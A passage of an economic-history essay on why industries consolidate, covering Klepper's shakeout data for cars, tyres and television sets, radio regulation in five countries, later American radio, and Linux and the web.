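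Wu agreed that the internet might be different. Its design separates the network from the services that run on it. Venture capitalists fund challengers to monopolies, whereas Wall Street had deprived Bell's competitors of credit. Americans had also become warier of very large organisations. But Facebook still grew more useful with each new member, and the cost of competing with Google's search engine was rising.

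Sixteen years later, both men have proved partly right. The old telephone monopolies did not come back, but the two companies Woolley credited with opening up the telephone have faced antitrust cases. The Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024, accusing it of degrading competitors' products to keep customers, and Google was paying $26 billion a year to protect its position in search, according to *Is Antitrust Enough?* (Eby, 2026). Abundant capacity removed the telephone companies' bottleneck, but new bottlenecks formed in the software that runs over the network.

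Wu's 2025 book *The Age of Extraction* is about those new bottlenecks. In a 2026 Columbia News interview, *Can Economic Growth and Egalitarianism Become Balanced?*, he said small sellers could make good money on Amazon until it raised its fees and began charging them for advertising. Facebook broke most of its early privacy promises. Wu says the platforms moved from enabling other people's businesses to extracting money from them in the 2010s, once the platforms had monopolies.

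Amazon's treatment of small sellers is a kind of closing that *The Master Switch* mostly overlooked. Amazon kept admitting them on terms that got worse each year, whereas the Commerce Department shut amateurs out of broadcasting. Counting suppliers would miss this, because the number of sellers can rise while the platform takes more from each of them.

Wu proposes antitrust enforcement, including breakups and rules that keep platforms out of certain businesses. One precedent he cites is IBM's 1969 decision, under antitrust pressure, to sell software separately from its computers. He credits it with creating the independent software industry. His evidence is Japan, where companies went on selling software and computers together and few independent software companies emerged outside games. Eby replies that Japanese companies also faced exclusionary American procurement rules and heavy trade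 pressure in the 1980s. Eby may be right, but a comparison of two countries can't settle the question.

Eby also doubts that the platforms changed character in the 2010s, since their investors had expected monopoly profits from the beginning. He thinks Washington benefits from dealing with only a few companies, because it can order them to hand over data or cut off a sanctioned country. This would make government a less reliable opponent of consolidation than Wu hopes.

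### Shakeouts in cars, tyres and television sets

Wu chose a handful of industries that made good stories. The economist Steven Klepper and his colleagues worked more systematically, identifying every firm that entered an industry and recording its founding date, origins and date of exit. They studied shakeouts, in which the number of firms falls sharply while output keeps growing.

Consolidation can begin when a market has barely started to grow, as it did with American cars. The number of car makers started to fall in 1907, the year before Ford introduced the Model T, and was down 60 percent within 16 years, according to *Science and industry evolution* (Buenstorf and Heinisch, 2018).

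The table combines Klepper's counts for three industries, from *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, with counts of radio set makers and stations from Maclaurin and Scott.

| American industry | Firms at the peak | Firms later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 | 9 | 97 percent |
| Tyres | 278 | 43 | 85 percent |
| Television sets | 105 | 21 | 80 percent |
| Radio sets, 1925 to 1927 | 215 | 72 | 67 percent |
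| Radio stations, 1927 to 1934 | 681 | 583 | 14 percent |

By 1930, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had more than 80 percent of the car market, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,130. Four tyre makers had over 70 percent of the tyre market. Klepper's fourth extreme case, penicillin, started with far fewer firms. A wartime advertisement in the National Library of Medicine's *Making Yellow Magic* mentions 21 firms that the government had designated to make the drug.

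Radio set manufacturing looks like an ordinary shakeout, though the number of manufacturers recovered to 110 by 1934. Broadcasting was more unusual, because hardly any other industry that consolidated kept so many of its firms.

Early entrants were much more likely to become leaders. Of the 105 firms that began making tyres between 1901 and 1911, 11 became leaders. Of the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925, only five did, and almost no firms entered for more than fifty years after that. In television, seven of the 72 firms that entered from 1946 to 1948 became leaders, compared with one of the 84 that entered in the next nine years.

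Klepper explained this by the cost of research, which a firm pays once and spreads over everything it makes. A simple version shows how it works. Suppose a firm that makes *Q* cars a year and spends *R* dollars on better production methods cuts the cost of each car by *b*√*R* dollars. The square root means that each extra dollar of research helps less than the one before. The firm's gain is:

$$\text{gain} = Q\,b\sqrt{R} - R$$

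The gain is largest when the firm spends:

$$R = \left(\frac{bQ}{2}\right)^2$$

The saving on each car is then *b*²*Q*/2, so a firm ten times as large cuts its unit cost ten times as much. If *b* is 0.03, a firm that makes 20,000 cars spends $90,000 on research and saves $9 a car, while one that makes 200,000 spends $9 million and saves $90 a car. If competition then lowers the price by $30, the large firm is still $15 a car better off after paying for the research, while the small one is $25.50 worse off.

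The large firm can use its profits to grow, which makes the next round of research worth even more to it. Eventually no newcomer starts large enough to break even, so entry stops and the smaller firms leave. This resembles Sutton's account of escalating costs, but in Klepper's version firms differ in size, and early entrants have had longer to grow.

His theory also explains why radio stations survived when car makers did not. A station could not broadcast beyond its transmitter's range, however good its programmes were, so it could spread a bigger budget over only a few listeners. Networks could add cities, so consolidation happened among them.

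### Other explanations of shakeouts

Shakeouts are so common that economists have several theories of them. In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, Jovanovic and MacDonald attribute the tyre shakeout of the 1920s to one invention, the Banbury mixer of 1916, which mechanised the mixing of rubber. Firms that failed to adopt new methods had to leave the industry. Jovanovic and MacDonald found that the number of cars sold did not explain the exits.

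Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, tested three theories of this kind against the records of all four industries. According to AcaWiki's page on the paper, they concluded, with qualifications, that the evidence favoured growing returns to research.

Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, offer another explanation. Many firms buy their first equipment when an industry is born, and the time to replace it is a good time to quit. They found that American airlines that closed had planes averaging 17 years old, compared with 10.4 for the survivors. Faster technical progress makes equipment obsolete sooner, so the shakeout should come earlier. With interest at 7 percent a year and upkeep at a tenth of a machine's price, they calculate that the first wave of replacement comes after about 20 years if technology improves by 5 percent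 a year, and after about six if it improves by 30 percent. Their evidence on timing covers only eight industries, but in those the shakeout came sooner where prices had fallen faster.

All these theories predict that shakeouts are normal. For different reasons, they also suggest that AI developers could face one, since research is the largest cost at the frontier and chips improve quickly. But the theories concern firms that sell similar products to the same buyers, which not all industries have.

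### Industries that kept their firms

Lasers are the best-known exception. *Latent Submarket Dynamics and Industry Evolution*, by Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper, describes how the American laser industry kept gaining producers for its first 35 years. A laser for cutting steel could not replace one for eye surgery, because they differed in wavelength and power. Each use was a separate market, too small to repay a big research budget, so small firms survived and new designs brought in new firms.

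A more versatile design, the diode-pumped solid-state laser, began to do the work of several older types, and their small markets merged into one large enough to justify heavy spending on cheaper production. The number of American laser producers fell from 172 in 1996 to 87 in 2007. Specialised AI models for tasks such as translation and speech recognition were also once separate businesses, until general models could do both.

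German laser makers used the same technology but had no shakeout. Their number levelled off in the late 1990s and had not fallen significantly 50 years after the first firm entered. Buenstorf and Heinisch, who followed 184 firms, think universities are part of the reason. Academic start-ups mostly did worse than other firms at first, but later ones were more competitive, after Germany changed how universities and industry worked together and began to fund such companies. These newer start-ups replaced firms that closed, as new educational radio stations had replaced old ones until 1927.

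The early leaders in semiconductors included General Electric, RCA and Philco, which had made vacuum tubes, but Intel, AMD and others later overtook them. Many of these newer companies were founded by employees who had left an established firm to pursue an idea it had not taken up. Klepper called such companies spinoffs and found that they outperformed other start-ups. He wanted courts to interpret trade secrets narrowly so that people could leave and compete. He also noted that American car, tyre and television makers declined after newcomers could no longer enter those industries. AI has had important spinoffs too, including Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

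### Five countries with the same technology

Every country had the same radio technology in the 1920s, so comparing countries helps to separate the effects of technology from those of policy.

| Country | Who could broadcast by the early 1930s | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 600 stations, the strongest mostly tied to NBC or CBS | Advertisers |
| Britain | The BBC | Owners of receivers, through a yearly licence |
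| Soviet Union | The state | The state |
| Netherlands | Several listeners' associations | Their members |
| Australia | A public service and dozens of private stations | Receiver licences for the first, advertisers for the second |

Britain closed radio to competition almost at once. The Post Office wanted to avoid the American confusion, so in 1922 it persuaded receiver manufacturers to form one company, the BBC, which became a public corporation in 1927. When a general strike shut down the newspapers in 1926, the BBC gave airtime to both the government and the opposition, as Zuckerman recounts. Although it was the only broadcaster, it earned a reputation for independence. Its monopoly on radio lasted until 1973, though from 1964 pirate stations on ships off the coast played pop music to millions of listeners. In 1967 Parliament outlawed supplying them, and the BBC started its own pop station.

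The Soviet government used radio to reach a population that was mostly rural and often unable to read. It put loudspeakers on factory walls and on poles in town squares. Later it installed wired speakers in homes that carried a single channel, so listeners could not tune to other stations.

Dutch radio began with separate associations for Protestants, Catholics and socialists, and a fourth for a general audience. The Netherlands had only two main transmitters, and in 1930 the government gave equal shares of the airtime to these four large associations and a little time to smaller groups. From the 1960s new associations could join if they recruited enough members.

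A Dutch association could count on its broadcasting hours, whereas American stations that shared a frequency, such as Nebraska Wesleyan University's, had to keep defending theirs. The Dutch associations were more secure partly because the churches and parties behind them already had schools, newspapers and unions and could protect their interests in parliament.

Australia first tried receivers locked to the one station the buyer subscribed to, but few people wanted them. In 1924 the government switched to two classes of station, one funded from licence fees and the other free to sell advertising. The licence-funded stations became the core of the Australian Broadcasting Commission in 1932, while private stations multiplied alongside it.

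Interference led all five governments to ration the airwaves, but the number of broadcasters depended on how each government did so. The Netherlands had far fewer channels than the United States but gave its churches and unions a more secure place on the air. Starr emphasises another American decision, not to spend public money on broadcasting. The United States adopted public service broadcasting about half a century after Britain, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Case for Digital Public Infrastructure*.

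### American radio after 1934

The networks' dominance did not last. In 1943, after the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's 1941 rules, NBC sold the weaker of its two networks to the businessman Edward Noble for $8 million. That network became the American Broadcasting Company (ABC). *The Master Switch* leaves this out, which Starr regards as a serious omission because the episode does not fit Wu's picture of a commission that served Sarnoff.

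The sale made only a modest difference to concentration. If NBC and CBS each had 48 percent of network sales and Mutual had 4 percent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 4,600. Splitting NBC into companies with 30 and 18 percent would lower it to about 3,500, still more concentrated than a market of three equal firms.

New licences and television did more to loosen the networks' hold on radio. The commission let the number of AM stations grow from under 1,000 in 1945 to over 2,000 in 1950. In the 1950s national advertisers moved from network radio to television, and radio stations turned to records and local sponsors. Radio became less centralised than it had been for a generation, but NBC and CBS went on to lead television, with ABC third.

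FM radio, which Edwin Armstrong patented in 1933, sounded better than AM and could have opened the industry earlier. Wu argues that Sarnoff kept it from becoming important until the 1970s. The government also hurt FM in 1945 by moving it to a higher band, which made several hundred thousand receivers useless. But Australia, where Sarnoff had no influence, started FM in 1947, closed it in 1961 for lack of listeners and tried again only in 1975. Starr argues that FM struggled because AM was already too well established. In the 1960s the US Federal Communications Commission stopped many owners in larger cities from repeating their AM programmes all day on FM. They had to offer something different, and by the end of the 1970s FM had more listeners than AM.

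The next consolidation followed a change in the law. Until 1996 a company could own at most 40 American radio stations. The Telecommunications Act removed that limit and let one company own up to eight stations in the largest cities. Within a few years Clear Channel grew from about 40 stations to about 1,200, roughly a tenth of all commercial stations. The number of owners fell by about a third while the number of stations rose slightly. Companies had already wanted to buy more stations, and the new law allowed it; no new technology or shortage caused the consolidation. Debts from those years helped push Clear Channel's successor, iHeartMedia, into bankruptcy in 2018.

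Small stations returned by the same route. In January 2000 the Federal Communications Commission created licences for nonprofit stations of up to 100 watts, which reach a few miles. Commercial broadcasters and National Public Radio complained of interference, and in December Congress ordered wider spacing between stations, which kept the new ones out of most big cities. A study for the commission later found little interference. Congress relaxed the rule in a law that took effect in January 2011, and by the mid-2020s nearly 2,000 low-power stations were broadcasting. Established stations had again used interference to argue against newcomers, but this time they only delayed them.

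Podcasting, which got its name in 2004, needs no licence. A podcaster can put audio files on any server and list them in a feed, a small file in the standard RSS format that any player can read. From 2019 Spotify spent hundreds of millions of dollars on podcast companies and exclusive shows, hoping to draw listeners away from other players. By 2024 it was putting its biggest show, Joe Rogan's, back on rival services, because a show on every player can reach more listeners and so sell more advertising. YouTube has been a stronger challenger to the open feed. It hosts the files, recommends shows and sells the advertising, so podcasters who depend on it have much less use for the feed.

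### Linux and the web

Linux, the operating system that Linus Torvalds released in 1991, has stayed open for 35 years. Its license lets anyone copy and change it, but whoever distributes a changed version must publish the changes, so no company can improve Linux privately and sell the result as its own. Intel, Google, Red Hat and many others pay engineers to maintain it because each sells something that needs a good operating system. The work is also easy to divide, since an engineer can repair one part without rebuilding the rest. Since 2017, all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers have run Linux.

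Android phones use Linux too, but Google controls the app store and maps that most customers want, and these are not open. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly because phone makers who wanted those apps had to promise not to sell phones with altered versions of Android. Anyone could still copy the code. Amazon did so for its Fire Phone of 2014, which lacked Google's store, sold badly and was discontinued within about a year. In China, where Google's services are blocked, phone makers run their own app stores on the same open code. Control of the services built on the open code therefore depended on which services were available, and in China the government decided that.

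In the early 1990s the web competed with Gopher, a menu system for finding documents that the University of Minnesota had created and many universities used. In 1993 the university announced that it would charge some users for Gopher's server software. A few weeks later CERN, the physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the web, gave up its rights to the web's code. Developers moved to the web, helped by the arrival of a browser that could show pictures, and Gopher faded.

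Publishing a web page still requires no permission, but people usually need Google to find it, and many small businesses reach customers through Amazon or Facebook because that is where people are. Zuckerman reported in 2019 that Wikipedia was the only noncommercial site among the hundred most visited. It spent about a quarter of one percent of what Facebook did, because volunteers wrote it and readers' donations covered most of its budget. An open project can therefore lead even at the layer where companies usually win, but Wikipedia's sister projects, such as its volunteer newspaper, have not matched its success.

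### What separates the cases that closed from those that stayed open

The next table shows, for each case, whether a supplier could win customers across the whole market by spending more, and whether newcomers could still enter.

| Case | Could extra spending win the whole market? | Could newcomers still enter? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American networks, 1927 to 1945 | Yes, one programme served every city | Rarely, since most strong stations had signed contracts | Two companies led |
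| Cars, tyres and television sets | Yes | Not once they needed to start large | Severe shakeouts |
| American lasers before the mid-1990s | No, each use needed its own type | Yes | No shakeout |
| American lasers afterwards | Yes, for the versatile type | With difficulty | Half the firms left |
| Dutch radio | No, the government fixed the hours | Yes, from the 1960s, by recruiting members | Several independent associations |
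| Linux | No, distributors had to share improvements | Yes | Open, with control above it |
| Web search | Yes | Legally yes, but at great cost | One dominant company |

The first question separates the cases well. A few firms pulled ahead where one supplier could spread a bigger budget over all customers. Many firms survived where the product or the law divided the market, or where rivals shared the benefits of spending.

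Scarcity is a poor predictor of which industries consolidated. Dutch radio had two transmitters but kept several broadcasters, while the number of car makers fell from 272 to nine without any particular shortage. Free copying protected Linux and the web's basic standards, but it did little for the layers built on them, where companies competed on things that nobody could copy.

Like Wu's cases, these are not a random sample. They are famous, and historians rarely write about industries where the number of firms barely changed. Economists' larger collections lean the other way, and Jovanovic and Tse say that most industries go through a shakeout. Someone who knew nothing else about a young industry should therefore expect a shakeout, without knowing when or at which layer it would come.

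An industry can also move from one category to another. American laser makers did well for 35 years before a better laser merged their markets, and Congress changed the ownership of radio in 1996 by removing the national limit on how many stations one company could own.
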